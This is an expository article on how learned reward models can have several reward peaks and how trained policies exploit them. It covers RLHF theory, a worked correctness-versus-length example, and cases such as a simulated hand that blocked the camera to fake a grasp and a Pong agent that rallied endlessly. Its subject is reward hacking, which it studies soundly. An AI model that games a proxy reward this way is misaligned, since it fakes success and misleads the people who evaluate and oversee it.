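# Multiple Reward Peaks in Learned Reward Models and How Policies Exploit Them

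## Reward models, policies and what a peak is

A reward model is a trained function that gives a numerical score to a behaviour or response. Developers fit it to judgements, usually people's choices between two answers to the same question, and then use its scores to train or steer a second system, the policy. The policy may be a language model, a robot controller or a game player. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution over actions or responses. The best-known method that combines the two is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the policy against the reward model. RLHF is attractive mainly because people find good behaviour easier to recognise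 than to demonstrate or to capture in a hand-written formula.

A reward model's scores stand in for the intended objective, which is what the designers want. The scores can rank a bad answer above a good one. They can also reach their highest values in several separate regions of behaviour, including some that nobody wanted, and a policy trained on the scores may settle in any of them.

### From comparisons to scores, and from scores to behaviour

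A typical record in the training data holds a prompt, the response that a person preferred and the response that the person rejected. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns the scores of two responses into the probability of a choice between them:

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = sigmoid(r(y₂) − r(y₁)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the two scores are equal, the formula gives each response a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to about 88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, which raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers those of rejected ones. The trained model scores any text, including kinds of text that no one compared, for which the score depends entirely on how the model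 generalises.

Only the difference between scores enters the formula. As Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out, one can therefore add any constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt and fit the data exactly as well. A score of 7 means nothing until one knows what other answers to the same prompt receive. (Reward models that learn from ratings of single responses, such as a toxicity label, do not have this freedom.)

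Developers then put the scores to work in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning they change the policy's weights so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is a prompt, y a response drawn from the policy π, and π_ref the reference policy, which is the policy before reward training. The second term is the KL penalty. It grows as the trained policy's distribution departs from the reference policy's, and the number λ sets how much that departure costs. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes the better-scoring ones more probable. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this, the yardstick for "better" is the average score of a group of samples, as Wu explains in *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods.

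In best-of-n, the policy produces n responses and the user gets the one with the highest score, with no change to the policy's weights. This keeps the output fairly close to what the policy would normally produce. Eisenstein and colleagues give log n − (n − 1)/n as an upper bound on the KL divergence, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and only about 3.2 for n = 64. Reinforcement learning has no such bound. With enough updates and a small λ, it can make the policy often produce a response that the reference policy would hardly ever have produced.

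### Three kinds of non-uniqueness

People say that "there is more than one solution" about three quite different situations.

Several reward functions may fit the same data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this can hold even with unlimited data, a property called partial identifiability. It is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in use. The constant from the previous paragraphs is an example. Adding 100 points to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change their order, so best-of-n picks the same answer and reinforcement learning has the same optimum. But the constant causes problems when several reward models' scores are combined by taking the median or minimum, because each model may have learned a different constant.

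Once a single reward function is fixed, the data no longer matter, but several responses may still share the top score. For example, two differently worded summaries of an article might both get the highest score the model gives to anything.

Different policies can earn the same expected reward, even when no two responses have the same score. Suppose responses A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0. A policy that always answers B earns 1 on average, and so does a policy that answers A half the time and C the other half. If A and B tied for the highest score, every mixture of the two would be an optimal policy, though a KL penalty can single out one mixture.

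Two responses can be separate reward peaks even when the policies that produce them are not. Suppose one policy always answers A and another always answers B. A continuous range of mixtures connects them, such as 90 per cent A and 10 per cent B, and the expected reward of each mixture lies between the rewards of the two original policies. Low scores for texts "between" A and B make no difference, because no mixture ever produces those texts. In *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2023) prove more generally that, in tasks with many steps, any two policies that earn at least a given reward are connected by a continuous path along which the reward never drops below that level. Their proof assumes finitely many states and actions and a condition called ergodicity (whatever the policy, the system can get from any state to any other and does not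 fall into a fixed cycle). It covers policies written out as tables of probabilities and, in an extension, one class of very large neural networks. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) contains a related theorem that, in fully observed problems, every policy has a continuous path to an optimal one along which the reward never falls.

A policy may still get stuck at the wrong peak, because the theorems concern expected reward without a KL penalty and show only that a path exists, not that training will find it. Training learns from samples, and if the policy answers B once in a billion tries, training will in practice never sample B. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quantifies a closely related difficulty using the reward variance, which measures how widely the scores spread over the responses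 that the policy is likely to produce. When the variance is small, the training objective is nearly flat. The paper proves that the time the policy needs to gain a fixed amount of reward grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The result holds however accurate the reward model is. Since the variance depends on which responses are likely, the same reward model can give a flat objective for one policy and a steep one for another.

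### Maxima, ties and plateaus

The image of peaks and valleys comes from biology, where Sewall Wright introduced fitness landscapes in 1932. In optimisation, Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel (2025), in *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes*, define a landscape as a set of candidates, a function that scores them, and a neighbourhood, which lists the candidates that count as close to each one. They treat low scores as good. The following definitions are theirs, adapted so that high scores are good.

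A global maximum is a response that no other response outscores. A local maximum is a response that none of its neighbours outscores. Two responses tie when their scores are equal, even if they are not neighbours. A plateau is a set of tied responses in which one can move from any response to any other through neighbours without the score changing. *The Road to VEGAS* (2012), a paper on searching such flat regions, uses the term portal for a response on a plateau that has at least one better neighbour. A peak is a single response or a whole plateau whose surrounding neighbours all score lower. A plateau with a portal is therefore not a peak, even though most of its responses may be local maxima.

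A small example shows how much hangs on the neighbourhood. Six responses stand in a row:

| Response | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

If only adjacent responses are neighbours, the row has two peaks: B, the global maximum, and the plateau of D and E, whose neighbours C and F both score lower. If a step can also skip over one response, B becomes a neighbour of D. D is then a portal, and the plateau is no longer a peak, even though the scores haven't changed. Local maxima, plateaus and peaks therefore depend on the neighbourhood as well as the scores, unlike global maxima and ties, which depend only on the scores.

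### Neighbourhoods in text

Each way of moving between candidates has its own landscape, which Terry Jones called the "one-operator, one-landscape" view in a paper for the Santa Fe Institute. *Is perturbation an effective restart strategy?* (Aleti, Wallace and Wagner, 2019) illustrates this by drawing one problem twice, smooth under one neighbourhood and rugged under another. For strings of ones and zeros, the obvious first choice of move is to flip one digit. Text has no such default, and at least three definitions of a neighbourhood are in use.

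Under the most literal definition, two texts are neighbours if they differ by a word or a punctuation mark, and the landscape of a reward model is then often very jagged. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, rewrote the test items of a standard reward-model benchmark in 28 ways that should leave the meaning, or at least the ranking, unchanged. For one leading reward model, changing a few words could reverse which of two answers scored higher. In the benchmark's mathematics items, every correct answer was in a box and every wrong one followed a heading. Swapping the two formats could reduce accuracy from above 95 per cent to 73 per cent. If scores change that much between near-identical texts, single-word edits will probably reveal a great many local maxima, most of them accidents of wording.

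The second option is distance in a vector space. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar lists count as close. *SAGE* (2026), which studies the search for better prompts, measures its landscape this way, using vectors of 3,072 numbers from an OpenAI embedding model. Paraphrases tend to be close by this measure, which fits the intuition that a peak is a kind of answer rather than one exact string. But the embedding model introduces its own distortions. The model used in *SAGE* accepts at most 8,191 tokens (word fragments), so the experimenters cut off the ends of 13 of the 96 prompts for one task. Two prompts that differed only after the cut would have had a distance of zero.

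A third way to define a neighbourhood is by the process that changes the behaviour. In *ReEvo* (2024), a language model rewrites search programs, and a program's neighbours are whatever the model produces from it in one move. The equivalent move in reward training is a single update of the policy's weights. An update shifts the probabilities of a huge number of responses together, including some that share hardly a word, so two responses can be close in training even if many edits separate them. For example, if the policy earns a high score for adding a confident closing line to an answer about tax, the update may well make such lines more common in answers about medicine.

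A count of a reward model's peaks therefore means little without a definition of the neighbourhood. A local maximum under single-word edits may not obstruct a policy in training, because training does not change the policy's outputs one word at a time. Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of n samples from the policy, however different its text is from the runner-up's, so neighbourhoods play no part in the choice.

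### Harmless maxima and unintended ones

Many questions have many good answers. A theorem may have a dozen correct proofs and a news article hundreds of good summaries, so a reward model that gave top marks to only one of them would be faulty. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) reports the same pattern for programs that language models write. The landscapes had many local optima with similar scores, particularly where the task was to design a heuristic for a hard combinatorial problem, and in the design tasks about 80 per cent of the programs fell within the best fifth of the scale. Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel note that engineers sometimes deliberately search for several optima because they want alternatives or a robust solution.

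A peak is unintended when the behaviour there does not meet the intended objective, regardless of the peak's height or the number of other peaks. A reward model whose only peak is in the wrong place is worse than one with fifty peaks in the right places. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give the example of a flawed evaluator that assigns the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. They attribute such cases to compression, because a single number has to represent truthfulness, tone, safety and much else, and different behaviours end up with the same score. When the two arguments tie, which one the policy produces depends on its initial tendencies, chance in sampling or how easy each is to produce. Identifying the bad peak requires information beyond the scores, such as a mathematician's assessment of the proof.

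*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy reward with the result that performance under the true reward is poor. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines poor performance as earning less true reward than a base policy. Under this stricter definition, a policy can reach an unintended peak without hacking the reward. For example, its summaries might have grown far too long but still be more useful than the base policy's.

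## Why comparison data can leave several peaks: a worked example

A reward model can acquire unintended peaks even if people judge every pair of responses sensibly and developers collect unlimited data. This can happen when two features of a response always occur together in the data, because the comparisons then contain no information about responses that have one feature without the other.

Suppose that each response has a correctness c and a length l, both between 0 and 1. People care only about correctness, and the true reward is 2c. In the training data, though, better answers are always longer, to the point that c = l in every response. Now take the function

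r(c, l) = (c − l)² + c + l

When c = l, the squared term vanishes and r equals 2c. For example, r and the true reward both give responses at (0.8, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.3) scores of 1.6 and 0.6, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 73 per cent chance that a person picks the better response. The two functions also agree on every other pair in the data, so r fits exactly as well as the true reward, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not change that.

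The data allow several peaks but do not require them, because other functions fit just as well, including 2l, c + l and c + l − (c − l)². The last two have a single peak at (1, 1), where the response is fully correct and as long as possible.

### Three equal peaks

Away from the line c = l, r and the true reward part ways. At the corners of the square they have these values:

| Response (c, l) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
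|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward r | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| True reward 2c | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

No response scores above 2. Along any straight line through the square, r is either linear or a parabola that opens upwards, so its highest point is at one of the ends. Therefore, only the corners can be maxima.

The slopes of r show that the three corners are separate peaks. The slope is 1 + 2(c − l) as correctness increases and 1 − 2(c − l) as length increases. At (1, 0), these slopes are 3 and −1. Correctness is already at its maximum there and length at its minimum, so any small move lowers the score. The same is true by symmetry at (0, 1), which represents a very long answer that is entirely wrong. At (1, 1), both slopes are 1 and neither correctness nor length can increase, so any small move again lowers the score. Halfway along the edge from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the score dips to 1.75.

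### Which peak the policy reaches

Suppose the policy has two parameters, c and l, and always produces the response they describe. Gradient ascent repeatedly moves the parameters in the direction in which the score rises fastest, while keeping them between 0 and 1. The two slopes add to 2, so c + l rises at a constant rate. Their difference is 4(c − l), so any gap between correctness and length grows exponentially, as e^(4t) after time t.

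At the starting point (0.3, 0.2), correctness is 0.1 higher than length. Both rise at first, but correctness rises faster and reaches 1 when length is about 0.40. With correctness at 1, the slope for length is 2l − 1, which is negative whenever l is below one half. Length therefore falls to 0, and the policy ends at (1, 0) with short, correct answers.

From (0.2, 0.3), the same thing happens with the roles reversed:

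| Stage | c | l | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Early in the climb | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Correctness at its highest | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.55 | 0.80 |
| Length reaches 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.76 | 0.80 |
| On the edge | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.84 | 0.40 |
| End | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The true reward doubles before it collapses, while the learned reward rises throughout. Someone who inspected the answers midway through the run would have found them much improved.

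Starting points closer to the line c = l, such as (0.28, 0.22) and (0.22, 0.28), lead to (1, 1). If the starting points are spread evenly over the square, about 36 per cent of runs end at (1, 1) and 32 per cent at each of the other two peaks. Best-of-n has different odds with the same reward function because the score falls off more steeply around (1, 0) and (0, 1), so fewer samples near those corners score almost 2. With samples spread evenly over the square and a very large n, the winner lies next to (1, 1) about 60 per cent of the time and next to the worthless corner about 20 per cent. If the policy only produces responses with c = l, best-of-n never reaches the worthless corner.

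The example is artificial. A neural network trained on such data might learn 2c, r or something else, depending on its architecture and initial weights, and only measuring real reward models can show how much they disagree. But the example does show that a reward model can fit the comparisons perfectly and still have a peak at a worthless response.

### Harmless and harmful ambiguities

In their paper on partial identifiability, Skalse and colleagues describe a source of data as a function f, which turns a reward function into the data that it would generate. A second function, g, turns a reward function into whatever the developers want to compute from it, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for that purpose exactly when, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

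f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

In the worked example, 2c and r generate the same data but have different sets of optimal responses, so the condition fails.

It holds for the constant that we can add to all the scores for a prompt. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) calls this constant the "prompt-only offset". Potential shaping is a more general version for tasks with many steps. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The additions cancel along the way, so the total changes only by an amount that depends on the starting state. For example, a robot that gets a bonus for approaching its charger loses it when it moves away, so it gains nothing by going back and forth.

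*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a reward model that learns a mean and a spread for each response. Multiplying both by the same positive number changes neither the predicted choices nor the ranking of responses. But under a KL penalty, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving λ, so the policy moves further from the reference policy. The paper shows that two additional kinds of label on single responses, which it calls anchors, determine the scale, but only for the kinds of prompts and responses that the data cover.

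The problem in the worked example is incomplete coverage, a limit that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) both point out. By contrast, Skalse and colleagues prove that if people compare all possible fragments of behaviour, and choose between them with the probabilities that a Bradley-Terry formula gives, infinite data determine the reward for every step that can occur in the environment. This result depends on people making mistakes, because the choices of a judge who never errs reveal only the order of the fragments. If people choose the better fragment 73 per cent of the time in one pair and 88 per cent in another, the frequencies also show how large the differences in reward are.

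Real judges do not follow the formula exactly, and some of their choices may have little to do with the merits of a response. A hurried judge might pick the longer answer by default. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparison frequencies alone cannot separate reward from attention and defaults, so more labels of the same kind or a larger reward model will not separate them either. Rewards inferred from demonstrations have a similar weakness. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no model of how people act on their preferences will ever be completely accurate, so they analyse how much inaccuracy the inference can tolerate.

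### When comparisons do not determine the best policy

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) examine the usual assumption that people compare two segments of behaviour by the total reward within each. They find three settings in which, under this assumption, even infinitely many comparisons covering all pairs of segments of a given length can be insufficient to recover the optimal policies.

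Comparisons can fail to show which action is better even when people choose without error. In the paper's example, a safe action earns 0, while a risky one leads with equal probability to a loss of 10 or a win. If the win is 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average and is the better choice. If the win is 9, it is worth −0.5 and is the worse one. People rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their choices are the same. The problem can also occur without chance. Suppose an agent can quit at once for −10 or finish a task in two steps. If each step earns −4, finishing is better, and if each earns −6, quitting is better. Yet comparisons of single steps come out the same, because −4 and −6 are both better than −10.

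Tasks of variable length have the problem even when people's choices are noisy. Take a maze in which every step costs one point until the agent reaches the exit. Adding two points to every step changes no comparison between segments of equal length, but the agent now earns a point per step and does best by never leaving. The addition of a constant, which is harmless when a policy gives one response to a prompt, thus reverses the goal when the policy can decide how long to go on. Knox and colleagues report that learning with the usual assumption went catastrophically badly in grid worlds of this kind unless they added a workaround. (Their result does not contradict the theorem about complete coverage, which allows comparisons between fragments of different lengths, even empty ones, and these reveal the constant.)

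When segments are one step long, the comparisons also contain no information about the discount factor. Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or 1.5 points on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.5, the later reward is worth 0.75, so the agent should take the point now. With a factor of 0.9, it is worth 1.35, so the agent should wait. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known applications to language models use one-step segments. The problem seems minor there as long as the whole response counts as a single action, because there is no later reward to discount. It would matter if developers reused the reward over a multi-turn conversation.

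Knox and colleagues propose to model people's choices by regret, defined here as how far a segment departs from optimal decisions. They compare a car that is speeding towards a wall but has not yet hit it with one that avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first car has the higher total reward but also the higher regret. They prove that infinitely many comparisons based on regret recover the optimal policies, and their model also predicted human participants' choices better than one based on total reward. But the model assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour, and the proof requires comparisons of every possible pair of segments, so it does not apply when the data cover only responses with c = l.

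A reward that leads to the right policy in one environment may fail in another. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes. Rewards of 1 and 1 for these outcomes have the same average as rewards of 10 and −8, so demonstrations by an expert who maximizes average reward fit both. If the environment changes so that the first outcome always occurs, the action is worth 1 under one reward function and 10 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for data with this ambiguity, the learned reward can take any value wherever the dynamics have changed. The result requires rewards that depend on the outcome as well as the action, and it applies more to demonstrations than to comparisons, because comparisons can distinguish the two outcomes directly.

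### Low training error and high regret

The worked example has no data from the worthless corner, which raises the question of whether a little data from every region would solve the problem. Lukas, in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, summarises a 2025 conference paper, written with Leon Lang and four other researchers, on when it would. The paper defines a policy's regret as the difference between its true reward and the best policy's, divided by the difference between the best and worst policies' true rewards. For a given error ε and limit on regret, a data distribution is safe if every reward model with an average error below ε on that distribution leads to a policy whose regret stays below the limit.

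Any distribution that gives some probability to every action in every state is safe if ε is small enough, but ε may have to be very small. Suppose one training response in a thousand now lies at (0, 1), where r is wrong by 2 points. The average error of r over the data is only 0.002, so a developer who accepts any average error below 0.01 would accept r, including its worthless peak. The general bound on ε shrinks with the probability of the rarest action, which may be tiny for language models.

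The negative result has two conditions: some policy must have high regret, and the data must give little probability to what that policy does. A reward model can then be accurate almost everywhere and still give its highest scores to the bad policy. Lukas illustrates this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The training data may contain plenty of low-scoring harmful answers in ordinary English, but hardly any in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A high score for that style would barely affect the training error. If there are enough such styles, no data distribution is safe, because the probabilities must add up to 1. With ε = 0.01 and 101 harmful styles that don't overlap, at least one must receive less than 1 per cent of the data.

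A KL penalty does not remove the problem. The optimal policy under the penalty multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With λ = 0.1, a response that the reference policy gives once in a billion tries needs to score only about 2.1 points higher than all the others to make up more than half of the output. Comparisons sampled from the reference policy almost never include that response, so its score can take almost any value without noticeably changing the training loss. The paper proves that RLHF is unsafe in this sense if every prompt has at least one bad response that is sufficiently improbable under the reference policy. Lukas expects real language models to meet that condition.

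### Unhackable proxies

A different approach is to ask what makes a proxy reward safe to optimise along any path. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise, the functions are unhackable, and increasing the expected proxy reward can never reduce the expected true reward.

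Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the true reward is 1 for the attic and 2 for the other two together. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom ignores the kitchen but is unhackable, because it never reverses the true order of two sets of rooms. The sizes of the true rewards can matter too. If they are 1, 1.5 and 2 for the attic, bedroom and kitchen respectively, a proxy that gives 1 point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen's true reward is 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable because it wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together (2.5) above the kitchen alone.

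These results assume that the robot either cleans a room or does not. If chance can determine whether it cleans, the proxy for the attic and bedroom becomes hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only if a coin lands heads, earns 0.5 on average under both reward functions. A robot that cleans only the kitchen earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward. The first robot therefore earns more than the second under the proxy but less under the true reward.

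Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all stochastic policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function corresponds to one direction of improvement in the space of those frequencies. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies within a fixed margin of the best, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets leave room for small changes in every direction.

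For a finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition the original theorem omitted, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on a single line. The paper derives the result for stochastic policies from a more general theorem that also covers errors in a learned model of the environment.

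### Worst cases and limited optimisation

None of these theorems gives the probability that training will go wrong. In the analysis of regret, a single adversarial reward model is enough to make a data distribution unsafe, even if no training run would ever produce it. Lukas stresses this and calls the results "weak evidence" that present techniques are not ready for high-stakes use. Skalse and colleagues likewise call their definition of hackability arguably too strict, since a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking and a tiny reversal counts as much as a catastrophic one. The definition is also symmetric, so it covers excellent policies with low proxy scores. Training is unlikely to find such policies, and they give the example of a robot that learns to wash dishes, which probably won't solve climate change in the process.

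Skalse and colleagues leave open whether a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation, and recommend restricting either the set of policies or the optimisation itself. Both work in the example of correctness and length. Restricting the policy to responses with c = l makes r and 2c rank all policies identically. Training that starts at (0.2, 0.3) and stops when c reaches 0.40 doubles the true reward. Knowing when to stop is difficult, because r is still rising at that point and only checking the answers themselves would show that correctness has peaked.

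Another option is to choose a policy that guards against the worst reward function that is still plausible. In the example, the data determine scores only for responses with c = l, so a policy that guards against every reward function that fits the data would choose (1, 1). *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops a related method that trains the policy against the worst reward within a given correlation with the proxy, and reports better worst-case rewards in five test environments.

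One can also collect the missing comparisons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) trains a policy on a hand-written proxy, collects comparisons between its behaviour and a reference policy's, and uses them to learn a correction to the proxy. On the paper's benchmarks, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. In the worked example, ten comparisons of (0, 1) with (0.5, 0.5) would typically favour 2c over r by about 100 to 1. But if training ended at (1, 0), the method would collect comparisons of that response instead. Both r and 2c score it 2, so the labels would leave the worthless peak at (0, 1) in place.

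## Learned rewards in simulated robots and video games

Unintended peaks appeared as soon as researchers combined learned rewards with large-scale reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (June 2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the built-in rewards. People watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices while training the policy on the model's scores, and they took new clips from the policy's latest behaviour. With 700 human comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robotics tasks. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a one-legged robot to do backflips.

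### The hand and the endless rally

In the best-known failure, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object with its hand. According to OpenAI's blog post about the project, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot instead put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it.

The learned reward peaked for a real grasp, as intended, but also for a hand in the camera's line of sight. The judges could not gauge depth because, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such anecdotes, they saw the scene from only one angle. More comparisons of the same video would not have helped, because people would have kept approving the false grasp. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could estimate depth.

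The second case comes from Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth and one scores when the other misses. In one test, Christiano and colleagues gave the reward model comparisons only at the beginning of training. Some agents avoided losing points but did not score any, and their rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly. The game's true score decided every comparison in this test, so human error did not cause this behavior.

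In Pong, the intended peak was winning points, the unintended one was never finishing a rally, and the missing data were clips of competent play. Christiano and colleagues explain that the policy's behaviour changes as it learns, so a model trained on early clips captures only part of the true reward. A beginner misses constantly and seldom scores, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won ones. If the reward model learned only a penalty for losing a point, an agent that wins every rally and an agent that never ends one would both get zero, the highest possible reward.

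### Features that predict the reward by coincidence

A reward model can fit its data by relying on the wrong feature. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) looked for such cases in reward models they had trained directly on the true reward, which should be easier than learning from comparisons. In one task, an agent had to reach a goal block in a small grid. The reward model had learned to give 1 point if no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise, which fitted the data because the agent covers the block when it arrives. When the researchers deleted the block from the image, the model gave almost the full point even though there was no goal to reach.

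The mistake did no harm in the original grid. In a grid with two goals, agents trained on the learned reward still performed almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true one. But Michaud and colleagues note that the mistake would be disastrous if the grid contained an object that removed all the goal blocks when touched, because the agent would head for that object and earn no true reward. Whether a flaw in a reward model creates an unintended peak can therefore depend on what the agent can do in its environment.

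Researchers call this kind of error causal confusion, meaning that the model relies on something that merely accompanies good behaviour in the data. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot feeds a patient with a spoon. They generated the training data by adding varying amounts of random movement to an expert policy, and used the true reward to label which of two attempts was better. The spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front, so the data contained very little movement behind the patient's head.

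The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, which is smallest at the mouth. The reward model instead learned a signed difference, which keeps changing in the same direction after the spoon passes the mouth, so its score kept rising as the spoon moved towards the back of the head. Along this line, the learned reward had no peak at the mouth, where the spoon was meant to stop. The model, trained on 52,326 comparisons, still correctly predicted 97.6 per cent of the preferences in a separate test set.

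| Measure | Policy trained on the learned reward | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 277 | 124 |
| True reward | −27 | 129 |
| Successful feeding | 60% | 99% |

The first row shows that the failure came from the reward model. If poor training were the only problem, the policy would have scored below the good policy on the learned reward too. More data raised the success rate, which was 6 per cent with only 780 comparisons, but did not solve the problem. Removing irrelevant inputs helped in another task but not in this one, because the true reward here depends on the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

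### Training a second agent from scratch

Tien and colleagues fixed the data before training the policy. When the data and the policy develop together, as in the 2017 method, a good policy may conceal a bad reward model. One way to check is to freeze the finished reward model and train a new agent on it from random weights. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devoted *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* to this test. They credit a short section of Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, with an earlier version.

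McKinney and colleagues call the agent that trains alongside the reward model the sampler, because it supplies the behaviour for comparison. They call the new agent the relearner. They generated the preferences by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to a known true reward rather than using human judges. Knowing the true reward let them measure how well each agent really did.

The main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that earns reward for running forwards and loses reward for effort. Each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, spread over 50 rounds. The experimenters kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps, or 20,000 to 160,000 steps between rounds. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five relearners on each model.

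Longer training produced better samplers but worse relearners. In an example run with 8 million steps, most of the compared segments showed behaviour with a high true reward, while in one with 1 million steps, they covered the range from bad to good much more evenly. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the first kind of data makes the reward model overfit to good running, so that it gives poor guidance to a new agent, whose first movements are random. The sampler had the advantage of starting with earlier versions of the reward model, trained when its own movements were still clumsy, whereas the relearner had only the final version.

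### A different peak or failed training

The HalfCheetah results don't establish that the relearners climbed a different peak. The relearners may have found movements that the frozen reward model scores higher than good running. Or they may have got stuck at a low local maximum, or in a region where the reward is too flat to learn from, the difficulty that Razin and colleagues quantify. If they got stuck, good running could still have the highest score.

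Scoring both agents with the frozen reward model would help to explain why the relearner runs worse than the sampler. If the relearner gets the higher score, it has found unintended behaviour that the model rewards more. If it gets the lower score, it has failed to find the behaviour with the higher learned reward. McKinney and colleagues report only the true rewards for HalfCheetah, so the question remains open.

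Tien and colleagues did make such a comparison for HalfCheetah, between a policy trained on the learned reward and one trained on the true reward, and found both outcomes:

| Comparisons used | Learned reward: its own policy / true-reward policy | True reward: same two policies |
|---|---|---|
| 780 | 1,608 / 1,101 | 1,627 / 3,447 |
| 52,326 | 191 / 816 | 1,237 / 3,447 |

When trained on 780 comparisons, the reward model scored the worse policy higher. Increasing the number of comparisons to 52,326 corrected the ranking, but the policy trained on that reward model still performed badly. Tien and colleagues attribute the poor performance to a failure of reinforcement learning and expect more careful tuning and longer training to fix it.

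The same may have happened to some of McKinney's relearners. But that can't fully explain their results, because they all used the same algorithm and settings. If the relearners did worse as the samplers trained for longer, the reward models must have changed in some way, even if only in how easy they were to learn from.

McKinney and colleagues ran a second experiment in a grid of 20 by 20 cells, divided by a wall with a gap two cells wide. The agent earns reward for staying in the half called "inside", and rewards range from −1 to +10. The grid is small enough to calculate a nearly optimal policy for the frozen reward model instead of training one, which rules out failed training as an explanation.

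Over 20 runs with a single neural network as the reward model, some relearners did much better than their samplers, and almost as many did much worse, with a true reward close to zero. The samplers had spent most of their time inside, so the comparisons hardly constrained the scores outside, and the networks gave some outside cells spuriously high scores. When such a score exceeded every score inside, it formed an unintended peak in the learned reward. The best policy under that reward was to go to the peak, and the relearner reached it.

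When McKinney and colleagues averaged five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Networks trained on different random draws from the same comparisons tend to give similar scores where there are data and make different errors elsewhere. If one network gives an unvisited cell a score of 12 and the other four give it 0, the average is 2.4, well below a genuine score of 10. Averaging would not remove an error common to all five. The samplers performed about equally well with one network and with five, so anyone who evaluated only the samplers would have missed the difference.

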